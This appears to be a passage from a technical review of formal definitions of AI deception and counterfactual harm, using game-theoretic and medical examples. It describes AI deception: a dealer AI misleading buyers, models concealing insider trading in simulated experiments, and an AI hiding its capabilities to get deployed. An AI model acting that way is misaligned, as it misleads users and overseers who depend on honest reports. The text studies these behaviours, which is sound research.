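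Such a discount can count as deception. Suppose the dealer's AI offers it on every car, sound or faulty, and each car costs the dealer \$5,000. A sale at the lower price earns \$4,300. If buyers were certain to buy anyway, the AI would earn \$4,500 by asking \$9,500, so it intends the purchase. This intention includes purchases of faulty cars, because guaranteed sales of only the sound ones would earn an average of \$4,050, less than the discounted price earns. The AI makes the same offer whether or not the car is sound, so it doesn't believe that the car is sound. The \$200 price cut therefore counts as deceiving everyone who buys a faulty car (own calculation).

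Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no notion of belief may be less precise than a continuous one. *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded measure based on regret, and *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a listener's beliefs are from the truth.

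Researchers also disagree about what counts as a belief in a language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* takes the pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict what the system does. Others hold that a belief requires an internal structure that represents the proposition. Belief as acceptance is closer to the pragmatic view, but it relies on only two hypothetical observations, while the pragmatic view draws on everything the system does.

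The condition on the signaller's own belief excludes honest mistakes. Suppose a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99 percent accurate thinks a ball was in and calls it in, but it was out. The umpire has intentionally caused the player to believe something false, but Ward and colleagues say this isn't deception because the umpire believed the call was right.

That condition compares the umpire's call with the call the umpire would have made on seeing that the ball was out. Suppose the umpire has taken a bribe to call every ball in, mistakenly sees this ball as in, and calls it in. The call would have been the same whatever the umpire had seen, so under the definition the umpire doesn't believe the ball was in, and can count as having deceived the player. Most people would say the umpire was corrupt but, on this occasion, sincerely mistaken.

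Only the intention condition uses a reference policy. It excludes a case in which one submarine has to tell another where a minefield is. The first sends the correct location, but noise garbles the message and the second forms a false belief. The first intended to influence where the second went, but not to send it the wrong way, because no alternative signal would have become more attractive if the second had been guaranteed to go the wrong way. The first therefore did not deceive the second.

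This condition concerns the target's decision, whereas Carson's definition requires the deceiver to intend the false belief. The difference is easy to miss because beliefs in the model are inferred from decisions. The discount above qualifies under this condition because the AI wanted the sale, even though it was indifferent to what the buyer thought about the engine.

### The war game

The main example in both 2023 papers is a *war game*. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The signaller gains 2 if the target doesn't attack, and another 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The target gains 1 by attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. In the equilibrium studied in both papers, the signaller always defends and the target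 would attack only if the signaller retreated, so the target never attacks.

When the signaller is weak, the target leaves it alone, as it would if it knew the signaller was strong. Had it known the truth, it would have attacked. It therefore has a false belief. The signaller defends whatever its type, so it doesn't count as believing that it is strong. (Nor does a signaller that really is strong, which is odd, because it has observed its own strength.)

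Whether the signaller intends to prevent an attack depends on which alternative policy is used for comparison. Sahbane and colleagues compare always defending with the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak. Always defending earns an average of 2.9, made up of 2 for avoiding attack and an average of 0.9 for choosing the action that suits the signaller's type. The honest policy averages 2.8, because it earns 3 when the signaller is strong but only 1 when it is weak and the target attacks. If the target were certain not to attack, the honest policy would earn 3.0 and the signaller would prefer it. Under this comparison, the signaller therefore intends to prevent the attack, and it deceives the target whenever it is weak.

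The signaller has two other alternatives. It could always retreat, or it could retreat when strong and defend when weak. The table compares all three alternatives with always defending (own calculation). The last two columns show whether the target would still mistake a weak signaller for a strong one under each alternative.

| Reference policy | Expected utility if the target never attacks | Does the signaller intend to prevent an attack? | Same mistake if the target keeps its policy? | Same mistake if the target adapts? |
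|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3.0 | Yes | No | No |
| Always retreat | 2.1 | No | No | Yes |
| Reversed | 2.0 | No | Yes | No |

If the reference policy is "always retreat" or the reversed policy, the intention condition fails, so the signaller does not count as deceiving anyone. The figures are averages over both types, and the signaller is strong nine times in ten. Under both of these policies a strong signaller retreats, which doesn't suit it, and even a guarantee of no attack wouldn't make up for that. The published verdict therefore holds only because the reference policy is honesty, which is a natural choice but not one that the three conditions require.

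A separate problem is that the belief condition requires only that the target has a false belief, although Ward and colleagues explain it as meaning that the target "is in fact caused to have a false belief". If the target couldn't see what the signaller did, leaving the signaller alone would earn the target 0.9 on average and attacking would earn 0.1 (own calculation). The target would therefore still not attack, and would still be wrong about a weak signaller. So by defending, the weak signaller sustains a false belief that the target would have had anyway.

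To test for causation, we could also require that the target would not have held the belief otherwise, but this needs another baseline. The weak signaller passes this test if the alternative is honesty but fails if the alternative is giving no signal. For the other two policies, the result also depends on whether the target can adapt, as the last two columns of the table show.

Older logical definitions distinguish these cases explicitly. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) describes definitions, built on Chisholm and Feehan's work, that separate causing someone to start believing something from causing them to continue believing it. The definitions also include an operator for letting something be the case, as opposed to bringing it about. In those terms, the weak signaller makes the target continue to believe a falsehood. Determining whether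 an AI has made people's beliefs less accurate requires distinguishing this from creating a false belief.

The war game also has an equilibrium in which the signaller always retreats and the target would attack only if the signaller defended. The target still never attacks and still mistakes a weak signaller for a strong one. But now only a strong signaller retreats to prevent an attack, because it would rather defend. Under the full definition of intention, which keeps track of settings, the intention is therefore present only when the signaller is strong, while the target's belief is false only when the signaller is weak, so there is no deception, whichever of the other three policies is the alternative. The abstract's shorter definition of intention doesn't mention settings and, read literally, implies that a weak signaller deceives the target by retreating, even though an honest weak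 signaller would also retreat. Under the 2022 definition, there is an incentive to deceive in both equilibria (own calculation).

### Training agents not to deceive

Sahbane and colleagues implemented the 2023 definition as a program. Given a policy and a reference policy, the program checks every setting and reports deception if all the conditions hold in at least one. They used it in the war game and a second game to compare two ways of training a signaller not to deceive.

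The first method uses *path-specific objectives*, from earlier work by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues. It removes the causal path through which deception benefits the signaller, which in the war game is the arrow from the signaller's action to the target's decision. During training, the target's decision comes from a fixed distribution whatever the signaller does. The signaller can then improve its score only by doing what suits its type, so it learns the honest policy. In the original game, this policy scores 2.8, compared with 2.9 for always defending (own calculation).

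But an agent trained this way also can't learn to influence the target for good reasons, such as to teach it or coordinate with it. Sahbane and colleagues designed the second game to show this. The signaller sees a number, 0, 1 or 2, each equally likely, and reports a number to the target, which then bets on what the signaller saw. The signaller gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it would gain more if the target bet on the next number up (counting 0 as next after 2). The deceptive policy is to report the next number on those occasions and the true number otherwise. The target still does best to trust the report, since it is right nine times in ten, whereas a bet without a report would be right only a third of the time (own calculation). When the path from report to bet is removed, the signaller can't affect its own score, so it learns nothing.

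The other method, *shielding*, leaves the game as it is and checks the policies. The algorithm starts with a reference policy known to be safe, then looks for one that performs better and checks whether it is deceptive compared with the reference. If the new policy isn't deceptive, it becomes the new reference.

| Method | War game | Number game |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | Deceptive; optimal | Deceptive; optimal |
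| Path-specific objectives | Not deceptive; best honest result | Not deceptive; suboptimal |
| Shielding | Not deceptive; best honest result | Not deceptive; best honest result |

Shielding does as well as or better than path-specific objectives in both games. But its reference policy changes during training, so the result can depend on the initial policy. In the war game, for example, it could start with "always retreat". This seems safe because the target's policy is fixed, so the target attacks every time and never mistakes a weak signaller for a strong one. But if the algorithm then considers "always defend" and compares expected utilities, the intention condition is not met, as in the earlier table, so the shield adopts this deceptive policy.

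If the algorithm instead compares utilities within each setting, it detects the deception, because a weak signaller who was certain to avoid attack would get 3 by retreating and only 2 by defending (own calculation). The published version checks the settings one at a time but doesn't specify which utilities to compare.

The number game has the same weakness. Suppose a correct bet is worth 1 to the signaller and the more profitable wrong bet is worth 2. If the reference policy is honesty, the deceptive policy raises the signaller's average from 1.0 to 1.1, and the signaller intends the wrong bets. If the reference policy is always to report the next number up, the signaller intends only the correct bets, because the wrong ones would have happened anyway, so its misleading reports don't count as deception (own calculation). A designer could end up with a similar reference by accident, by using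 an existing system that already misleads people.

Sahbane and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. Both games last a single step, the target never changes its policy, and the best policies are easy to work out without training. Checking every setting might be impossible in a realistic problem. They also note that shielding needs a safe policy to start from, and that nobody knows whether it reliably reaches good policies.

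### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

There is still no standard definition of deception. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* cites a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, which found that 39 percent gave no formal definition. Recent proposals differ from the 2023 definition mainly in what they compare the target's belief with and whether they require a belief at all.

The survey *AI Deception* sets three conditions for a deceptive signal. The receiver's action must bring the signaller an actual or potential gain, the action must be a rational response to what the receiver believes, and that belief must conflict with what the signaller believes. The receiver's belief doesn't have to be false, so a signaller who tries to mislead somebody but accidentally tells them the truth meets the last condition, but does not deceive them under the 2023 definition. Michael's case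 is less clear, because he convinced Gertrude that a bridge was safe without having any opinion about it. He meets the 2023 condition on the signaller's belief, since he didn't believe what he told her, but it's hard to see how her belief could conflict with an opinion he didn't have.

The survey also doesn't specify a baseline for the signaller's gain, and the choice of baseline can change whether the signaller gained from its signal. In the war game, a weak signaller that defends gets 2 more utility than if the target had attacked, 1 more than if the signaller had honestly retreated, and 1 less than if it had retreated unseen (own calculation).

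*Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) uses "purposeful deception" for equilibrium behaviour that arises because influencing an attacker's belief, and so its actions, improves the defender's result. In one example, the defender randomises so that the attacker assigns probabilities of 0.53 and 0.47 to two possibilities and expects the same payoff from attacking either of two assets, which leaves it unsure rather than wrong. Under belief as acceptance, the attacker could still have a false belief if it then attacked an asset it would have avoided had it known the truth, even though it was nearly undecided.

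Deception can also be defined without reference to belief. *Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios* (Fritzen, Forney and colleagues, 2026) adds a "misinformation" action to a causal model. The action fixes what other agents will see if they later investigate a variable, whatever its true value. The implicit baseline is what the investigation would have shown without that action. This approach makes planning against false evidence easier to compute, and it suits social games like Mafia, in which players lie about their secret roles. But it doesn't cover an agent who misleads by saying nothing or by giving a true answer.

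*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* drops the requirement that the target form a false belief but keeps the requirement of intent. It defines deceit as producing an output that misrepresents what the system knows, with the intent to mislead the recipient and achieve an objective. The paper's argument for requiring intent starts with a machine that uses two coin flips to decide whether to trade on inside information and whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the machine trades and doesn't admit it, but this concealment happens by chance, not because of its effect on anyone. The machine wouldn't count as deceptive under the 2023 definition either, because it doesn't choose its policy for any reason.

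The same paper also examines where a deceptive strategy comes from. Under the 2023 definition, an agent can deceive whether it worked out the strategy itself or took it from a prompt. The paper's simulated trading experiments compared models that had a motive to conceal an inside tip with models that had also received instructions on how to conceal it. The instructions raised the preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

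These comparisons take place inside a game, and the agents may disagree about which game they are playing. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends the framework so that each agent can have its own, possibly mistaken, model of the game and of what the others believe. In the paper's example, a human who can see an AI's capabilities is testing whether the AI reports them honestly. The AI wrongly thinks that the human can't see them and that the human is checking whether it is too capable to deploy. Its capabilities are high with probability 0.1, and it gains 1 if the human deploys it and loses 1 otherwise.

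In the game the AI thinks it is playing, the human deploys a highly capable AI if it pretends to be weak and rejects it if it is honest. In the real game, the human sees through the pretence and rejects the AI, but would have deployed it if it had been honest. So the AI expects to gain 2 by hiding its capabilities but actually loses 2 (own calculation). The AI doesn't deceive the human, who has no false belief, but it is clearly trying to. We can find that intention only by using the AI's own model of the game.

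The AI would again be trying to sustain a false belief. In the AI's version of the game, the human gains 1 by deploying a weak AI and loses 5 by deploying a highly capable one. Without a report, the human would gain 0.4 on average by deploying the AI, and so would deploy it anyway (own calculation).

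## Counterfactual harm measured against a default action

The definitions of deception leave open whether the deceived person is any worse off. A car buyer who wrongly believes the engine is sound may still have paid a fair price. Harm therefore needs its own definition and baseline. On the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues turn this account into a formula by comparing the action with a default action. Whoever asks about the harm has to choose that default.

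### The definition

Suppose an agent takes action $a$ in circumstances $x$, and outcome $y$ follows. $U$ is the utility of the person affected, which the agent may know or care nothing about, and $\bar a$ is the default action. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\big(0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\big).$$

Here $y^*$ is an outcome the default action might have produced. We find its probability using the same three steps as in the gas grill example, with the default as the new action. The maximum leaves out cases in which the default would have been no better for the person. Cases in which it would have been worse count towards the *benefit*, $b$, which has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

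Averaging over the possible outcomes gives the expected harm and benefit of an action before anyone takes it. Richens and colleagues prove that these account for the whole difference in expected utility between the action and the default (Theorem 1):

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,x]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid\bar a,x]=\mathbb{E}[b\mid a,x]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid a,x].$$

Compared with the default, the person does better, worse, or the same in each setting. The benefit is the sum of the gains, and the harm is the sum of the losses. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm that comes with an equal amount of extra benefit.

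The default action never does any harm, because its outcome is compared with itself. If an action and the default swap roles, harm becomes benefit and vice versa.

### Two treatments

Richens and colleagues introduce their definition with the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. With either treatment, 80 percent of patients survive, but they say doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

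Their causal model gives each patient three independent hidden traits. Half of all patients are *robust*, so they recover without treatment. Forty percent are *resistant* to treatment 1, which does nothing for them. Treatment 2 kills the twenty percent who are *allergic* to it and cures everyone else. The table shows what would happen to 100 typical patients (own calculation). It ignores resistance in robust patients because they survive treatment 1 either way.

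| Hidden traits | Patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, not allergic | 40 | Live | Live | Live |
| Robust, allergic | 10 | Live | Live | Die |
| Not robust, not resistant, not allergic | 24 | Die | Live | Live |
| Not robust, not resistant, allergic | 6 | Die | Live | Die |
| Not robust, resistant, not allergic | 16 | Die | Die | Live |
| Not robust, resistant, allergic | 4 | Die | Die | Die |

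If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm of an action is the proportion of patients who die under it but would have lived under the default. Richens and colleagues take no treatment as the default. The expected harm is then 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2, from the ten patients who are robust and allergic. The other two rows of the next table use the same model with a different default (own calculation).

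| Default action | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 |

Treatment 1 is the less harmful of the two if the default is no treatment, but the more harmful if the default is treatment 2. The ranking changes because of the 16 patients who die under treatment 1 but would have survived under treatment 2. They count as harmed if the default is treatment 2, but not if it is no treatment.

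Richens and colleagues mention that taking the largest harm over all possible defaults would remove the need to choose one, but they don't find this desirable in any of their examples. Here it would give both treatments a harm of 0.16 (own calculation), which loses the distinction the example was meant to illustrate.

### Penalizing harm

To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues replace the utility with a *harm-penalized utility*,

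$$V(a,x,y)=U(a,x,y)-\lambda\,h(a,x,y),$$

where $\lambda$ is the agent's *harm aversion*. If $\lambda$ is 0, the agent maximizes expected utility as usual. If it is positive, the agent accepts an extra unit of harm only in return for at least $1+\lambda$ units of extra benefit. With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores $0.8-0.1\lambda$, so any harm aversion at all favours treatment 1. With treatment 2 as the default, treatment 2 scores 0.8 and treatment 1 scores $0.8-0.16\lambda$, so any harm aversion favours treatment 2 (own calculation).

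An action is *strictly harmful* if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. By Theorem 2, an agent with positive harm aversion that maximizes the harm-penalized utility never takes a strictly harmful action, because switching to the other action would raise its score. This is true in any environment, for any utility function and any default action.

The next two theorems are about *factual* objectives, which depend only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome that actually occurred. The rewards and cost functions of standard machine learning are factual. Both theorems assume that the best outcome of each relevant action is better than the worst outcome of any other. Under Theorem 3, the environment can always change so that maximizing the person's expected utility permits strictly harmful actions. Theorem 4 extends this to every factual objective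 if there are at least two actions besides the default.

The proof of Theorem 4 uses environments in which the outcome statistics of each action are the same but the amount of harm it does differs. For example, suppose that all the patients who die under treatment 2 would also have died untreated, while all those who die under treatment 1 would have lived without it. Both treatments still have survival rates of 80 percent, but treatment 1 now has a harm of 0.2 against no treatment and treatment 2 has none (own calculation). An objective that penalized deaths under treatment 2 more heavily would have been right in the original environment but is wrong in this one. Retraining the agent wouldn't help, because the objective depends only on the outcome statistics.

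Both theorems are narrower than they sound. An agent that maximizes expected utility can take a strictly harmful action only if another action has exactly the same expected utility, so Theorem 3 concerns how such an agent breaks ties. The proof of Theorem 4 restricts which actions the agent can choose from. Without that restriction, an objective that rewards only the default action is a counterexample. This objective is factual, but it never leads to a strictly harmful action, because the default does no harm (own calculation).

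Since the theorems hold for any default, they give no reason to prefer one default to another. The guarantee in Theorem 2 covers only the default used in the penalty. An agent that penalizes harm compared with no treatment will choose treatment 1. That choice is strictly harmful when treatment 2 is the default, because treatment 2 saves just as many people and does no harm relative to itself (own calculation).

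### Alice's investment

In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an investment for Alice. She has invested \$80 and expects a return that is normally distributed with a mean of \$100 and a standard deviation of \$100. The assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a trade that adds \$10 to the return for certain, or cancel the investment and give Alice her \$80 back. The default action is to leave the investment alone.

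An assistant that maximizes the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so if Alice would have lost \$100, she now loses \$2,000. A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return, never makes the clever trade. If it is risk-averse enough, it cancels the investment, because its objective penalizes even variation that the market would have caused anyway. A harm-averse assistant multiplies the investment by 20 if $\lambda$ is below about 11.9 and otherwise makes the clever trade, which always leaves Alice \$10 better off than the default. Richens and colleagues consider this an advantage of harm aversion over risk aversion.

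We can test how far this depends on the default by using their Theorem 5, which gives the expected harm when returns are normally distributed and the same market movement drives them under both actions:

$$\mathbb{E}[h\mid a]=|\Delta\sigma|\,\varphi(z)-\Delta U\,\Phi(-z),\qquad z=\frac{\Delta U}{|\Delta\sigma|}.$$

$\Delta U$ is the expected return of the action minus that of the default, and $\Delta\sigma$ is the action's standard deviation minus the default's. $\varphi$ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution, and $\Phi(-z)$ is the area under it to the left of $-z$. If the action is cancelling and the default is leaving the investment alone, $\Delta U$ is −20 and $\Delta\sigma$ is −100, so the expected harm is \$50.69. If the two are swapped, $\Delta U$ is +20 and the expected harm is \$30.69. The two harms differ by \$20, the difference in expected return, as Theorem 1 requires.

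In their appendix, Richens and colleagues enter +20 instead of −20 when calculating the harm of cancelling, apparently a sign error. The result is the harm of the opposite choice, but this doesn't affect their conclusion, because cancelling is worse than the clever trade with either sign. All figures in the table are this report's own calculations using Theorem 5.

| Action | Expected return | Harm if the default is leaving it alone | Harm if the default is cancelling |
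|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | \$100 | \$0 | \$30.69 |
| Clever trade | \$110 | \$0 | \$26.68 |
| Multiply by 20 | \$2,000 | \$158.30 | \$179.72 |
| Cancel | \$80 | \$50.69 | \$0 |

Cancelling would be a reasonable default if, for example, Alice had already asked for her money back. The clever trade then has an expected harm of \$26.68, because the market might leave her with less than \$80. With this default, the harm-averse assistant multiplies the investment by 20 if $\lambda$ is below about 10.7 and otherwise cancels (own calculation). Like the risk-averse assistant, it now gives up the clever trade. The advantage that Richens and colleagues describe comes from both penalizing harm and treating the existing investment as the default.

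### Choosing a dose

Richens and colleagues also apply their definition to a published dose-response model for the antipsychotic aripiprazole. The model combines data from several randomized trials and predicts how much a patient's score on a standard symptom scale will improve at a given dose. The default action is a dose of zero.

Average improvement is greatest at a dose of 19.3 mg a day. With a harm aversion of 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Near the maximum average improvement, small further improvements come with large increases in harm, so a somewhat lower dose can reduce the expected harm by 90 percent while lowering the average improvement by only 2 percent.

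These percentages are reductions in an expected harm that is already very small, because almost everyone in the model does better on 19.3 mg than with no treatment. Using the model's published parameters, the expected harm at that dose is only about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10.4 points (own calculation), so it takes a large $\lambda$ to change the dose.

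A dose of zero is a sensible default for deciding whether to start the drug, but a psychiatrist considering a higher dose would naturally compare it with the patient's current one. If the patient already takes 10 mg, the expected harm of moving to 19.3 mg is about 0.21 points, roughly 40 times as much as with a default of zero, because many more patients would have done better on 10 mg than would have done better on no drug. With this default and a harm aversion of 100, the best dose is between 12 and 13 mg (own calculation). Changing the default from 0 to 10 mg therefore has a larger effect on the recommended dose than raising the harm aversion from 0 to 100.

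### Four patients who died

Richens and colleagues don't give a general method for choosing the default. They argue that people who ask whether something was harmful usually have a comparison in mind, which the context makes clear, and they illustrate this with further cases about the two treatments.

Suppose a patient receives treatment 1 and dies. To judge whether the treatment harmed the patient, we would typically compare it with no treatment, and by that comparison it did not. If the guidelines require treatment 1 but the doctor gives the patient nothing and the patient dies, the context suggests treatment 1 as the default, so the doctor's inaction was harmful. If a bystander with no duty of care gives a patient nothing and the patient dies, the default is no treatment, so the bystander did no harm, although Richens and colleagues add that failing to help may still be morally reprehensible.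 Finally, suppose a doctor follows the guidelines by giving treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues think the question here is really about the treatment itself, so the default should be no treatment rather than treatment 2, and the patient was harmed.

The table gives the harm in each case, which is the probability that this patient would have survived under the default action, given that they died (own calculation).

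| What the patient received | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |

The negligent doctor and the bystander do the same thing with the same result, but the doctor's harm is 0.6 and the bystander's is 0 because the default reflects their different duties. Richens and colleagues treat a familiar philosophical example the same way. Alice does no harm by deciding not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, unless she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for them. These verdicts are sensible, but someone has to decide what Alice or the doctor owed before calculating the harm, so the formula can't serve as independent evidence that they failed in their duty.

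If the untreated patients in a trial receive extra care, the measured benefit of the treatment depends on whether we count the effect of that care. Richens and colleagues handle this with path-specific harm, a version of counterfactual harm that includes only effects along chosen causal paths.

### When the guideline is the default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that if harm is measured against a default action, an agent who takes that action can never do harm. In their example, a doctor prescribes a medicine to a patient, who then has a very rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. They think the doctor has clearly harmed the patient. But the most obvious default is to follow clinical guidelines, which the doctor did, so the measured harm is zero.

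Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a basis for comparison, not the action that morality recommends. Giving treatment 2 may be right if treatment 1 is unavailable, even though treatment 2 has a harm of 0.1 compared with no treatment. On their view, the definition implies only that the default action is harmless compared with itself, just as a drug has no effect compared with the same drug.

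This answers the objection if we can choose a new default for each question. It's less convincing for an automated system, whose designers have to fix the default in advance. Richens and colleagues themselves suggest training medical systems with a harm penalty in which the default is the standard treatment the patient would otherwise have received. If that is treatment 2, a system that uses it has zero measured harm for every patient, including those who die of the allergy, while a system that switches to treatment 1 has a harm of 0.16. With any positive harm aversion, the trained system would keep using treatment 2 (own calculation), because the penalty doesn't count the people treatment 2 kills who would have lived without treatment.

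Using no treatment as the default causes a different problem. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022, expanded in 2026), Beckers and colleagues point out that a doctor who treats nobody would then harm nobody. They consider this highly problematic because minimizing harm would favour no treatment over treatment 2. Their own definition gives harms of 0.16 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 2. The harm-penalized utility is less extreme, since it also includes the benefit of the lives that treatment 2 saves. If treatment 2 is the only one available, an agent prefers to treat nobody only if its harm aversion is above 3 (own calculation). Such an agent would let 30 more patients in every hundred die to avoid harming ten.

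### What trials can reveal

As the pill example showed, a trial can't identify the patients who died under one treatment but would have lived under another. It can only limit how many there could be. If a proportion $p$ of patients recover under the action and a proportion $q$ under the default, then

$$\max(0,\;q-p)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[h]\;\le\;\min(q,\;1-p).$$

The expected harm can't exceed the proportion of patients who would recover under the default ($q$) or the proportion who don't recover under the action ($1-p$). Dawid and Senn (2023) derive equivalent bounds in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. When the default is no treatment, both treatments have $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.5$, so each has an expected harm between 0 and 0.2 (own calculation). The figures of 0 and 0.1 come from the assumptions about the three hidden traits, not from the survival rates, so a trial that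 recorded only treatment and survival couldn't show that treatment 1 is less harmful than treatment 2.

With some other defaults, a trial can establish that harm occurs. If either treatment is the default, giving no treatment has an expected harm between 0.3 and 0.5. So a trial would show that withholding treatment harms at least 30 in 100 patients, but not which ones.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the true causal model is often unknown. They suggest using the upper bound on harm instead, which ensures that the agent is at least as cautious as intended. But this bound is 0.2 for both treatments, so an agent has no reason to prefer treatment 1, and if its harm aversion is above 1.5, it treats nobody (own calculation). They also point to machine-learning systems that have learned to make useful counterfactual inferences from medical images and other complex data, and argue that people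 reason counterfactually without perfect models. The aripiprazole results show how much a causal model can add to the data. The model behind them assumes that the part of a patient's score unrelated to the drug would have been the same at any dose, which a trial that gives each patient one dose cannot test.

More information about patients can narrow the bounds. Suppose a blood test identifies robust patients, and a trial of treatment 2 records each patient's test result. All robust patients survive untreated and 80 percent of them survive treatment 2, so the harm among them is 0.2. Nobody else survives untreated, so the harm among the rest is 0. The average harm across all patients is therefore exactly 0.1, and the same method gives exactly 0 for treatment 1 (own calculation).

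But doctors who had this test would no longer need to know the harm. They could leave robust patients untreated and give everyone else treatment 2, which would save 90 percent of patients instead of 80 (own calculation). They could find this policy just by comparing survival rates within each group. This supports Dawid and Senn's main argument that doctors should use whatever they know about a patient to predict the outcome of each treatment, and that asking about unobservable counterfactual outcomes adds nothing to the decision.

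### The precision-medicine debate

Dawid and Senn were responding to Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who had proposed that doctors consider each treatment's probability of benefit (the chance that a patient would recover only if treated) and probability of harm (the chance that they would recover only if untreated). Mueller and Pearl also showed that combining trials with observational data can narrow the bounds on these probabilities, though Dawid and Senn argue that the necessary conditions almost never hold in practice.

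Beckers and colleagues connect this debate to the harm-penalized utility. Mueller and Pearl don't state a decision rule, but seem to suggest treating a patient only if the probability of benefit is more than $1+\lambda$ times the probability of harm. Richens and colleagues would use the same rule with no treatment as the default. If $\lambda$ is 0, it reduces to the standard rule of choosing whichever option gives the higher recovery rate.

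Dawid and Senn call Mueller and Pearl's approach "dangerously misguided". Their simplest argument is that the standard rule maximizes the number of recoveries, so whenever another rule recommends something different, fewer patients will recover. In their example, 49 percent of patients recover with treatment and 21 percent without it. The probability of harm could be anywhere from 0 to 0.21. If it is 0.21, the probability of benefit is 0.49, and a doctor with a harm aversion above 4/3 would withhold the treatment. Withholding it would mean 28 fewer recoveries per hundred patients (own calculation). Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, likewise conclude that when the outcome is death, more people will generally die under the counterfactual approach.

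That is correct, but supporters of harm aversion can knowingly accept this drawback. Richens and colleagues define a harm-averse agent as one willing to give up some expected utility to avoid a greater amount of harm. Someone who thinks killing a patient is worse than failing to save one may accept more deaths overall. The original comparison avoids this conflict because treatments 1 and 2 save equal numbers of people, which makes the drawback look smaller than it can be.

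An example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil makes this drawback look absurd. A person forced to play Russian roulette must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. The utility function in the example gives the safer gun only half as much credit for saving a life as the more dangerous one. If the outcomes of the two guns are independent, the more dangerous gun has the higher expected utility.

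Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same numbers can make sense in another setting. In their example, a judge must choose between releasing someone before trial and imposing cash bail. Bail prevents the rearrest of about 14 percent of people, but causes the rearrest of about 12 percent who would not otherwise have been rearrested. The judge could reasonably give more weight to the harm the state does than to the crimes it prevents, and choose release.

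The two cases also differ in how natural it is to treat one option as the default. Release is a plausible default for a judge, since the state imposes bail. With that default, a judge who uses the harm-penalized utility would reject bail if their harm aversion was above 0.2. The same calculation leads to choosing the more dangerous gun if that gun is the default. But if the safer gun is the default, any harm-averse player chooses it (own calculation). Nothing in the story makes the more dangerous gun the default, so much of the absurdity comes from measuring harm against a default that nobody would have chosen.

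Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, raise a different problem, which arises when there are more than two options. They describe three ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis, with these hypothetical results:

| Option | Better result | Worse result |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis | 1/6 die |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 recover, with side effects | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis |
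| Weak antibiotics | 1/6 recover, without side effects | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis |

In this example, extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis ranks as worse than multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, which ranks as worse than latent tuberculosis. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switched to the option that helped at least as many patients as it harmed could therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, and then back to no treatment.

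This happens because the rule counts patients without considering how much each one gains or loses, and because each new treatment becomes the default for the next comparison. The definition by Richens and colleagues measures how large the gains and losses are. By Theorem 1, a switch raises expected utility whenever its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, so a series of such switches can never return to where it started. A fixed default also prevents cycles, because every option then has a single harm-penalized score (own calculation).

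Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the standard treatment. This definition always produces a consistent ranking for a given utility function, and trials can measure it. But it can't distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2, since both have an expected utility of 0.8. Sawant and Stensrud also find that the three tuberculosis options can come out in any order, depending on the utilities assigned to the outcomes.

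Koch and colleagues prove that counterfactual preferences in general satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if we define them over everything that would happen under each option, instead of only over what actually happens. These preferences can appear to violate the axioms when we translate them into a ranking of actual outcomes that depends on which options are available. A harm-averse agent therefore need not be irrational, though its utility function or default may still be a poor one.

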